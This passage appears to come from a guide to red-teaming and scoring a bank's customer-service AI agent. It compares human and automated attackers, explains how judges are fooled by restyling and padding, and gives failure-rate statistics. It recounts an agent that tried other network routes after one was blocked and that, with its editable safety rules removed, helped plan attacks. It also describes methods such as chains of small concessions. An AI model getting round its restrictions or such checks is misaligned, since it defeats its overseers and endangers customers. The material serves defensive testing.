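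For the bank, the safest use of a panel is to find conversations that a person should read, such as those on which the judges disagree. A unanimous verdict isn't a good reason to skip that check.

### Style, added text and length

A judge that works on one agent's replies may do worse when the replies are written in a different style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. Human labels stayed the same for at least 99% of the rewritten responses, but the judges' verdicts changed more. In the storytelling style, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard's fell slightly. Bullet points made all four judges a little more accurate.

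Adding harmless text had a greater effect. WildGuard had missed one of the 50 harmful responses, but it missed all 50 when a long harmless passage followed them. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate reached 94% with enough added text. The harmful content remained in every case. These were specialised judges reading single responses, so the figures don't apply directly to a current general-purpose model reading an agent's trace. The bank can still use the same method by restyling or padding violations that its staff have already labelled and checking that the judge still catches them. The original labels should mostly still hold, so they need only a quick human check.

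Long traces seem to be harder to judge, but the evidence is less clear. Wang and Gao report F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. JEV's F1 was 85.2 on traces of five to eight steps and 57.5 on those with more than 16, while GLM's fell from 78.5 to 50.6. But most of the long traces came from MCPHunt, the collection where violations were rarest and JEV and GLM did worst, so length may explain only part of the drop. The bank could test this directly by adding twenty routine turns to a conversation that contains a known violation.

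### When people disagree about the policy

The human labels can be unreliable too. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, two annotators labelled each of the 160 traces and agreed on only 128 (80%). On the other 32, the judge could match only one annotator, which lowered its overall agreement. Where the annotators agreed, the judge matched them on 109 of 128 traces (85%). Each annotator spent two hours on the 160 traces, so haste may explain some of the disagreement.

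People agreed much more often in *LPS-Bench* (2026), where they had a specific safety criterion for each case. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 traces, and the judge model matched 202 of those 210. This fits the argument for precise rubrics, but the two studies used different tasks, and the *LPS-Bench* annotators were project members.

A judge can sometimes agree with people as closely as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found, on 80 samples, an average correlation of 0.82 between judge and human ratings of final responses, compared with 0.78 between two humans. This is encouraging, but matching human agreement is a low bar where people often disagree. If two of the bank's policy experts can't agree on whether the offer to take half the payment was pressure, there is no correct answer for the judge to match, and the bank needs to clarify the policy before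 it adjusts the rubric.

A judge model may not follow even a clear policy if the policy conflicts with its training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges by changing the definition of safety in their instructions and counting how many verdicts changed. The judges mostly kept applying their existing standard of what was unsafe. They were better at using new facts. Explaining recent slang and events raised their average F1 by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm.

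Their main tests used short user requests, but the finding matters for company policies, which often forbid things most people would consider harmless, such as a friendly tip about savings bonds. A judge asked whether the tip was "unsafe" may pass it even if the policy forbids it. Asking a factual question, such as whether the agent recommended a financial product, should make the verdict depend less on the model's own standard. The bank can test this by having the judge score the same traces under its real policy and under one that permits investment advice. If the verdicts don't change, the judge isn't applying the policy.

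### Attackers that learn to satisfy the judge

The *PROBE* experiment suggested that an attacker optimised against a model scorer can learn to satisfy the scorer without achieving the goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this even in an attack that simply tries thousands of variations and keeps any response the judge flags. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms, because its additional attempts had given the judge more chances to flag a response wrongly.

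Coded scorers can have the same weakness. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA first trained an attacker on a single goal, using a coded detector as the reward. The attacks were often simple and exploited the detector. The researchers then trained on many goals, using a judge model with a separate rubric for each goal, and saw no significant exploitation. They based this on reading examples, so they may have missed subtler cases.

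Their results also show why the final score should come from a different scorer. On the kinds of goal used in training, the attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% when scored by a judge model. On new goals scored by coded detectors, it rose from 21% to 29%. The new goals may have been harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the attacker exploited the judge, but a gain is more convincing if it also appears with a different kind of scorer. The bank should likewise use one judge to guide its simulated attacker and another to produce the reported results, preferably a model from a different developer.

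### Reading the passes

Quoted evidence makes a judge's flags easier to review. A program can confirm that the quoted line appears in the trace, and a person can decide whether it supports the verdict. It is less certain that quoting makes the verdicts more accurate. In Wang and Gao's comparison, JEV, which gave no evidence, had a higher average F1 than GLM, which gave evidence (77.8 against 74.1), but GLM's flags were more often correct. The judges ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quoting.

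Quotes don't reveal missed violations, because a judge that wrongly passes a conversation doesn't quote the offending line. To find these violations, someone has to read a sample of the conversations the judge passed. Suppose the judge passes 1,160 of the bank's conversations and 12 of them contain violations. A random sample of 100 has about a one-in-three chance of including none of the 12. Reviewers can improve their chances by adding conversations from scenarios where the judge has missed violations before, such as those about pressure to pay. But they should keep some of the sample random, because the judge may also be missing violations in other scenarios.

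## Human testers compared with automated attackers

Scoring can only find violations in conversations that took place, so a test also depends on who or what produces the attacks. Parloa brings in a human tester after its simulated attacker has finished, but Deutsch doesn't say how much the tester adds. Studies that compare people with automated attackers have conflicting results. In one, a crowd of people broke every scenario, while an automated search broke about two thirds of them. In another, OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better than human testers.

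### How an expert probes an agent

A tester usually begins by finding out which tools the agent has, what data it can reach and what it refuses to do. Ordinary requests reveal much of this. A tester who works for the bank can also read the traces, which show tool calls that don't appear in the agent's replies.

The tester can use the map to form a hypothesis about a weak control. Suppose the bank's agent asks a customer to confirm a payment, then lets her correct the amount without asking again. The tester may suspect that the agent treats one confirmation as covering every later change. If so, the agent should also accept a new payee without asking again, which the tester can check in one more conversation. If the agent does ask for a new confirmation, the hypothesis was too broad, and the tester knows more precisely where the control works.

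Testers can also learn from refusals. An agent might refuse because of the caller's story, the wording of the request or the action itself, and a tester can change these one at a time to find out which. Starting a new conversation often helps, because otherwise the earlier refusal stays in the model's context. Jain and colleagues found that agents resisted better when they could see previous attempts.

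Testers also lead an agent through a series of small concessions. The agent might refuse to pay a stranger without confirmation, yet accept a corrected amount, then a corrected account number and then a corrected name. Each change looks routine, but together they replace the payment the customer confirmed with a different one. A rule that only checks for a confirmation somewhere before the payment call would pass this conversation.

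Finally, the tester repeats a successful attack in fresh conversations, because one success may be luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many didn't work a second time.

### A law firm's test of a consumer assistant

A law firm's 2026 article on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, describes a test that followed this pattern. The target was an assistant that handles everyday personal and business tasks for consumers. The testers started with only the chat window available to any customer and gained full administrative control of the environment the agent ran in.

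Before probing began, the firm set which accounts and data the testers could use, which actions were off limits, and when to stop. The testers then worked through increasingly serious questions. They first looked at what the agent could do, and learned that it would run arbitrary commands on its own machine. They next looked at whether it would help defeat its own restrictions. When one route to the outside network was blocked, the agent tried several others without being told to.

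With that access, the testers found that the agent's safety rules were in an ordinary text file that the agent's own account could edit. After they removed the rules, the agent became more willing to help plan attacks. It scanned its surroundings and wrote a plan for going further, which the testers didn't carry out. They also used its email access to show how one customer's agent could pass hostile instructions to another's.

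The firm describes the typical weakness as a chain of individually ordinary requests that together use an agent's tools and permissions in a way its developers never intended. A simulated attacker with a fixed goal, such as finding out an account balance, would have had no reason to look for an editable rules file.

An engineer reviewing file permissions could also have spotted the editable rules without talking to the agent, and an automated attacker with an equally open-ended brief might have taken the same steps as the human tester. The firm sells this kind of test and chose which engagement to describe, and a single success can't show how often manual probing finds problems that automation would miss.

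### Scripts and manual attacks on Crucible

The largest direct comparison comes from Crucible, a free online platform where users try to make language models reveal protected information or break other restrictions. Dreadnode, the security company that tested Llama Scout, runs the platform. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

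Only 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. The comparison uses this second measure, which counts each user's work on each challenge once:

| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| With both | 187 | 63.1% |

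The last two rows add up to the 347 cases with any automation. The automation was usually a user's own script, sometimes a simple one that tried variations in bulk. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, and those scripts could be much cruder than Parloa's simulated attacker.

The gap of about 22 percentage points doesn't show how much automation would help a given tester, because users chose their own methods. People who can write a script may also know more about attacking language models and be more persistent. The median user made only 18 attempts in total, and someone who tries a challenge twice and loses interest counts as a manual failure.

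The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to this problem because it was partly based on persistence. They had no record of which users ran scripts, so they inferred it from behaviour. Their starting rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models then helped label the rest.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Users have little reason to script a challenge they can solve by hand in a minute, so they tend to use scripts on harder ones. Many people who used both methods may have turned to a script only after failing by hand, which could explain their lower success rate. The true benefit of automation could be smaller or larger than 22 points, and measuring it would require assigning methods at random.

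Successful users who relied on automation took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes for those working by hand. Mulla and colleagues report that manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of these medians is 7.7. They acknowledge that quick manual solutions partly reflect easy challenges. They also measured time from the first submission, which excludes any time spent writing a script beforehand.

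Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. It reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, which would make about 410,000 attempts across its 868 automated sessions, nearly twice the total in the dataset. It also gives a manual solving time for a challenge that, according to its table, nobody solved by hand. These errors don't change the main success rates, but they are a reason not to rely on the paper's conclusions about which method suits which type of challenge.

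An automated session got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table after 613 failures, and few people would have continued that long. A user working by hand extracted a different secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a game.

### A crowd against an automated search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They checked the successes by hand to rule out any that only exploited the scoring.

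One of several kinds of attack came from a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each participant wrote text that the agent would encounter in a tool result, such as a message or a document. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and learned immediately whether the attack had succeeded.

The automated search did a similar job with three models. An attacker model read earlier attempts and wrote new ones, the target agent responded, and a critic model scored the result from 1 to 10. The attacker then revised the most promising attempts. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

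The people and the search both attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, or about 20. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29.

That comparison is between one run of the search and everyone who entered a competition. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios, so each can be compared with the search individually. The best succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

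A crowd of testers can break every agent it targets even if each tester usually fails, just as repeated attempts can break an agent that withstands most of them. If a hundred independent testers each have a 3% chance of finding a certain weakness, the chance that at least one finds it is about 95%. A bank that hires only one of them has a 3% chance of finding it. The difference is greatest for the weaknesses that are hardest to find, which may include the ones a bank most wants to know about.

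The competition's data fits this pattern. In the defended challenges with GPT-5 Mini as the agent, only about 0.2% to 1.3% of submissions succeeded, but participants beat every challenge. People in a real crowd aren't independent or equally skilled, though, and they can put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The search also ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues say that its results varied widely from run to run and would probably improve significantly with several independent runs. It would be fairer to compare several hundred people with several hundred runs. The experiment does show that one run of this search missed weaknesses that people could find, so a failed run shouldn't be treated as proof of security. It doesn't show that a single expert would reliably find those weaknesses.

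### What public competitions add

Participants in the largest competition attacked agents that already had a job and a policy, so it was closer to testing a deployed system than Crucible was. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes participants trying to make shopping assistants, financial assistants and other agents break their rules. The competition's paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts over a month, attacking 22 models in 44 scenarios and causing more than 62,000 policy violations.

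Every model in the competition broke its policy at least once in every scenario, but only about 3.4% of attempts, or one in 29, caused a violation. The paper's average of 12.7% is higher because it counts successes per user session, and a session can contain several attempts. In his talk, Zou gives a rate for the same competition of one violation in 25 chats, which matches neither the paper's totals nor the rounded totals in the talk.

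Attacks also carried over from one model to another. The paper maps the success rate for each pair of models, which Zou summarises as 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten a more robust model tended to work on weaker ones. A good attack found by a human tester can therefore be useful against many agents, including ones the tester never tried.

The competition organised by Dziemian and colleagues shows how much a crowd's results can depend on a few people. They grouped successful attacks with nearly identical wording and found one group whose template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 attacks in that group came from one participant. Without that person, a crowd of almost the same size might have missed this very general weakness.

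Attackers in this competition knew the conversation and the target tool call in advance, but not the full definitions of the agent's tools. They could change only one piece of content that the agent would read. The agent then took one turn, which could include several tool calls, so attackers couldn't persuade it gradually over a longer exchange. The organisers asked vendors to switch off separate filters that would have blocked some attacks. A real attacker might face those filters, but could keep trying for longer than the competition's three weeks.

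Throughout the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, though many later successes may have reused earlier ideas.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, further rounds of the competition ran through August 2026, and a new bug bounty pays people to attack agents in software that companies ship. Neither large competition's paper included an automated attacker with the same task and budget, so the papers show what crowds can do but not whether a machine would do better.

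### GPT-Red

OpenAI used a copy of the Dziemian competition for its own comparison. OpenAI's July post *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains how the company trained GPT-Red to find prompt injections.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, so the attacker and the models defending against it improved together. Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as part of a file or a web banner, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could have learned to refuse everything.

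As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find new ones. Training against several different defenders also made it harder to succeed by exploiting one model's quirks. SIRAJ's small attacker also learned from examples and feedback, but OpenAI used far more computing power to train GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) call the training run the largest documented for language model safety.

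In the copied competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios when attacking agents running on GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red teamers. GPT-Red's result is more impressive because the scenarios and their goals were different from those in its training.

The post doesn't state how many people took part, how long they had, or how many attempts they or GPT-Red made. Both percentages are rates per scenario, so they depend heavily on the number of attempts. A hundred people working for three weeks could get very different results from two people working for an afternoon, even against the same model.

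The human effort in OpenAI's comparison may have been limited. Humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios in that comparison, whereas in the original competition even the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 35%. GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and received fewer attempts than the other models. If OpenAI used the original human attacks, some of the 87% of scenarios without a human success may have hardly been tried on GPT-5.1. OpenAI may also have counted successes differently. The post doesn't give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

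GPT-Red had other advantages. It may have trained against models closely related to GPT-5.1, which comes from the same developer. GPT-5.1 was also an older model by July 2026, so a newer attacker could use techniques that became known after its release. But OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly all of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and that it succeeded against a live vending-machine agent. A weak human comparison is therefore unlikely to fully explain GPT-Red's strength.

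OpenAI may overstate how original GPT-Red's attacks were. It says an early version discovered a "novel class" of attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed fake reasoning among the common tricks people used in its spring 2025 competition. OpenAI's version may differ in its details, but this example isn't good evidence that automation finds kinds of attack that people miss. Rediscovering a human technique is still useful when an automated attacker can apply it thousands of times.

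OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The model has clearly improved against GPT-Red, but GPT-Red is now a less informative test of it because the model was trained on the same kind of attack. Human testers or a differently trained attacker might find failures that the training didn't cover. OpenAI says it will continue using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

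### Why the comparisons disagree

The three comparisons measured quite different things:

| Study | Automated attacker | People | Automated success | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Users' own scripts, some combined with manual work | Individual users working by hand | 69.5% of challenges tried | 47.6% of challenges tried |
| Nasr and colleagues | One run of a model-guided search per scenario | A whole competition, counted together | 69% of 29 scenarios | 100% of 29 scenarios |
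| Nasr and colleagues | The same search | The best individual who tried every scenario | 69% of 29 scenarios | 75% of 29 scenarios |
| OpenAI | A model trained at great expense to attack | Red teamers, with numbers and effort not given in the post | 84% of scenarios | 13% of scenarios |

Mulla and colleagues measured how often an individual succeeded, and their result would look very different if they had measured the crowd's collective success. Their table shows at least seven solutions for every one of the 30 challenges, so the crowd solved all of them. People working by hand, counted as a group, solved 28 of the 30, or 93%.

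Automated attackers have also changed considerably. Most of the Crucible data dates from 2024, when a user's automation might be a loop that sent slightly different messages. The search that Nasr and colleagues built in 2025 could interpret a failed attack and write a new one. By 2026, OpenAI had an attacker that had practised against defenders during training. Automation may have overtaken people at this kind of task, but the three results don't form a trend because the human side of the comparison also changed from study to study.

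Human and automated attack budgets are hard to compare, even within one study. A person writes perhaps a few dozen attacks in an hour, while a program can send thousands. Giving both sides 800 attempts would favour the person, who has much more time to think about each one, but giving both an afternoon would favour the program. Nasr and colleagues point out this difficulty. For a company, total cost or the number of days before a release may be a more useful limit than the number of attempts.

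The feedback attackers receive also affects their success. People in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues could watch an agent's reasoning, which might reveal that it had considered an instruction and rejected it. The automated search received the target's outputs and a critic's score. On the Crucible platform, users saw a chatbot's replies, which sometimes included error messages that revealed useful information. Human testers will look weaker in a test that shows them only a final refusal than in one that shows them the agent's reasoning.

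The type of task may matter most for a combined test. In all three comparisons, the organisers gave the attackers a goal, such as getting the agent to reveal a secret or make a particular tool call. An automated attacker can check each attempt against that goal and keep trying. Testers who probe the bank's agent also have to decide which goals are worth trying. In the supervisor example, nobody had told the tester to look for a second customer's balance. The three comparisons therefore don't measure how well people or programs notice a weakness that isn't written into a scenario.

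### What people find after automation has finished

None of these studies directly measures which weaknesses a person would find that the automated runs had missed. A company that already runs a simulated attacker needs to know that, rather than whether a person would beat it.

In the data from Nasr and colleagues, the automated search failed in about nine of the 29 scenarios, and the crowd of human testers succeeded in all nine. The people and the search worked separately, so the data doesn't show what testers would find if they chose where to attack after seeing the search's results. The best individual tester succeeded in about 22 scenarios and the search in about 20. That person must therefore have succeeded in at least two scenarios where the search failed, and possibly all nine, a range wide enough to justify very different budgets.

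OpenAI's result leaves a similar range. GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios, and human testers added between 0 and 13 percentage points, for a combined 84% to 97%, depending on how many of their successes were in scenarios that GPT-Red also broke. So little is known about the testers' effort that this range can't serve as an estimate of what a well-funded human team would add.

Crucible users who combined manual and automated attacks had a 63.1% success rate, lower than that of users who relied on automation alone. But many may have started by hand and written a script when they got stuck, which is the reverse of Parloa's order. Users again chose their own methods, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either. Mulla and colleagues recommend using human creativity to find a promising approach and automation to explore variations of it. This seems sensible, but their data doesn't show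 that it works better.

A company could measure what human testers add to its own tests. For example, after the bank's simulated attacker completes its planned 1,200 conversations, the bank could give the results to one group of testers and ask another group of similar skill to start without them. Both groups would get three days, and the same rules, judges and human reviewers would score their conversations. The reviewers would group findings by the weakness they exploit, so ten versions of the second-customer call would count once. The bank would then compare how many weaknesses each group found that the simulated attacker had missed.

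Comparing the two groups would show whether the automated results help testers. The results might direct testers to a weak part of the agent, as in the supervisor example, but they might also make testers concentrate on known problems and overlook others. With only a few testers, differences in skill between them could easily hide any effect, so the bank would probably need to combine results from several engagements.

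The simulated attacker should keep running for the same three days. Otherwise the bank might credit people with findings that more automation would have produced anyway. Giving both sides the same budget would be less useful, because $3,000 would buy around a million conversations at the price Humanbound reported, and most would repeat scenarios the attacker had already tried. The attacker would need new scenarios to make good use of the extra time, and the bank would have to decide whether a person or a model should write them.

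## What the numbers from a combined test can prove

Suppose the bank simulates 30 conversations for each of 40 attack scenarios against its agent, or 1,200 in all. The bank can use these numbers to work out how rare a failure the campaign would detect, a question Deutsch leaves open.

### When every conversation passes

If the conversations are independent and the scorer makes no mistakes, the formula for repeated attempts applies here too. When each conversation has probability p of ending in a violation, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

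| True failure rate | Chance of a failure in 1,200 conversations | Chance of a failure in one scenario's 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 1% | nearly 100% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 11% | 0.3% |

If the agent fails once in a thousand conversations, about three campaigns in ten will find nothing.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result. The bank solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to find the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,200 clean conversations, the 95% upper bound is 0.25%, or one conversation in 400. Drug-safety specialists use this rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. For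 the bank, a subgroup is a single scenario, and 30 clean conversations only give a bound of 10%, so the agent could still give in to one false supervisor in ten.

Lowering the bound to 0.1% in every scenario would take 3,000 conversations per scenario, or 120,000 in all. These would cost roughly $300 to $430 at the prices Blanco reported.

The usual error bars don't work when a test finds no failures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail score as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed share of failures. With no failures, s and the standard error are both zero, so by this formula the bank could be certain that its agent never fails. The formula relies on a normal approximation that needs plenty of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars are usually far too narrow for evaluations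 with fewer than a few hundred data points. Rare failures are a problem even in larger tests, since one failure in 1,200 would give an interval that extends below zero.

### Thirty versions of the same attack

The 1,200 conversations aren't fully independent, because the 30 in each scenario have the same attacker goal and test the same part of the policy. If the agent recognizes a fake supervisor once, it will probably do so again, so the bank learns less from the thirtieth conversation than from the first.

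Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The number of conversations per scenario is m, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. If ρ is 0, every conversation counts as a separate result, but if ρ is 1, all 30 conversations in a scenario turn out the same way and the campaign contains only 40 separate results.

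With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 1,200 conversations therefore provide only as much information as about 176 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 0.25% to about 1.7%.

The bound is higher because failures may be concentrated in scenarios the bank never tried. Suppose vulnerable scenarios fail in about 21% of conversations and all others never fail. Thirty conversations in a vulnerable scenario will almost certainly expose it, but if about 7% of all the scenarios the bank could have written were vulnerable, a sample of 40 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. Multiplying 7% by 21% gives an overall failure rate of about 1.5%, close to the bound from the design effect. The design-effect bound is only an approximation. If failure rates followed a smooth beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound would be about 0.8%.

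Repeating the same scenarios therefore helps much less than adding new ones:

| Campaign, with ρ = 0.2 | Total conversations | Effective conversations | Upper bound if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios × 30 | 1,200 | 176 | 1.7% |
| 40 scenarios × 300 | 12,000 | 197 | 1.5% |
| 120 scenarios × 10 | 1,200 | 429 | 0.7% |
| 400 scenarios × 3 | 1,200 | 857 | 0.35% |

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for ordinary agent tasks in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They calculate that running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. This implies a correlation of 0.83 between runs of the same task, higher than any they measured, but a correlation of 0.5 would still give a reduction of 65%. The drawback for the bank is that three conversations would reveal a scenario with a 10% failure rate only 27% of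 the time. A campaign of 400 short scenarios therefore estimates the overall failure rate more precisely but provides little information about any one scenario.

The right value of ρ depends on how similar the conversations are. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured 0.74 for maths problems made by changing details in a template, and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. The bank's upper bound would be about 5.6% if its conversations were as similar to each other as the maths problems, and about 0.5% if they were as similar as the programming tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 when they ran agents repeatedly on identical tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The bank repeats the attack but varies the caller's story, so its ρ may be lower, but neither study measured rare policy violations.

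Treating related questions as independent can badly overstate certainty. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from just ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller found that accounting for related questions made one benchmark's standard error three times larger.

A campaign without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. Qiu suggests using earlier results instead. On the programming benchmark, results from ten earlier systems predicted the effect of concentrating tasks in fewer repositories to within 3% for a typical new system, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Parloa could estimate ρ from its earlier engagements in the same way.

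### What judge errors do to the failure rate

Now suppose the agent fails in 1% of conversations, so 12 of the 1,200 contain a violation. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. On average, it catches 10.8 of the 12 violations and wrongly flags 35.6 of the 1,188 clean conversations, for a total of about 46 flags. The raw failure rate is 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. An agent with no violations would still get about 36 flags.

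If the bank knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. With a true failure rate θ, the expected share of flagged conversations is:

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

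For the bank, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 1%.

The bank only has estimates of the judge's error rates, and small changes in those estimates can greatly change the corrected failure rate. Suppose staff labelled 30 violations, of which the judge caught 27, and 100 clean conversations, of which it passed 97. The corrected failure rate is then 1%. It would be 2.1% if the judge had passed 98 clean conversations, and about −0.2%, which is impossible, if it had passed 96. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) reports that negative estimates are common when epidemiologists use this correction.

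Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes this uncertainty:

standard error = √[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here f is the flagged rate, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and violating conversations that staff labelled. The bank's standard error is about 2 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from zero to about 5%. Roughly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Labelling 1,000 clean conversations instead of 100 would lower the interval's upper limit to about 3%. Labelling more violations would hardly change that limit, but the bank still needs them in order to learn which violations the judge misses.

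These intervals treat the 1,200 conversations as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to allow for clustering as well, in a study where a model classified comments on scientific papers. Each of 10,000 repetitions drew whole papers at random, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range that the labelled sample supported, and applied the correction. The spread of the results gave the interval. The bank could do the same, drawing whole scenarios instead of papers.

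When violations are rare, the correction may not be worth the labelling. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which it does better than having people label a random sample and ignoring the judge. By their formula, with a 1% failure rate and this judge, the human-only estimate would have about a quarter of the corrected estimate's variance, even if the judge could score unlimited conversations. The correction would do better only if the judge's specificity exceeded about 99.3%. The bank's judge is therefore more useful for finding violations than for measuring how often they happen.

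### Comparing the agent before and after a fix

The correction can also mislead when the bank compares two versions of its agent, because the judge must make errors at the same rates in the labelled sample and the campaign. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of violations differs between the two, so the bank can add extra violations to the labelled sample.

A judge's error rates may differ between versions of an agent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on answers from two models. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. A value of 0 means the judge flags good and bad answers equally often. Correcting for the judge's errors involves dividing by this value, so a small value magnifies any error. In one comparison, using the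 same error rates for both models put them in the wrong order with high confidence.

A repaired agent might explain its refusals at greater length, for example, and the judge might mistake more of those explanations for violations, so the bank should label conversations from both versions. Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, worked better with weak judges. It starts with the failure rate in a human-labelled sample of the agent's conversations, then adjusts it according to how much the share of conversations the judge flags differs between that sample and the full campaign.

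The bank should also compare the versions scenario by scenario, because a scenario that is difficult for one version will usually be difficult for the other. Miller shows that pairing removes this shared variation. If the two versions' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, his formula halves the variance of the difference. (His worked example says it falls by a third, but the numbers he gives lead to a half.)

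### When a rule and a judge check the same violation

If a deterministic check and a judge both look for the same violation, the bank can flag a conversation when either detects it or only when both do. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the medical names for these policies, "believe the positive" for the first and "believe the negative" for the second.

Suppose the rule has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. If its errors are independent of the judge's, these are the expected results:

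| Who must flag | Sensitivity | Specificity | Violations missed, of 12 | False alarms, of 1,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 70% | 99% | 3.6 | 12 |
| Judge alone | 90% | 97% | 1.2 | 36 |
| Either | 97% | 96.03% | 0.4 | 47 |
| Both | 63% | 99.97% | 4.4 | 0.4 |

With the either-flags policy, the bank misses a violation only if both scorers miss it, so the miss rate is 30% × 10% = 3%. But a false alarm from either scorer is enough to flag a clean conversation, so this policy raises more false alarms than either scorer alone. The both-must-flag policy removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more than a third of the violations.

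Independence is a strong assumption. If the rule misses every violation that the judge misses, flagging whatever either one flags has a sensitivity of 90%, the same as the judge alone. In Mohammadi's experiment, the rules and the judge together caught 259 of the 300 faults, but would have caught about 286 if their errors had been independent. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, accounts for dependence between the tests by adding covariance terms to the formulas. The bank can instead count how many labelled violations each scorer caught and how many both missed.

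False alarms also increase as the bank adds rules. With 20 independent rules, each with a specificity of 99%, about 18% of clean conversations would set off at least one rule.

For a hard invariant, the bank should flag a conversation when either scorer does and have a person check it. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes a similar process in HIV testing, where a sensitive test comes first and only people who test positive get a more specific and possibly more expensive one. The second test can remove false alarms but can't recover a case the first one missed. The bank therefore also needs to review some of the conversations that neither scorer flagged.

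### Dividing the human review

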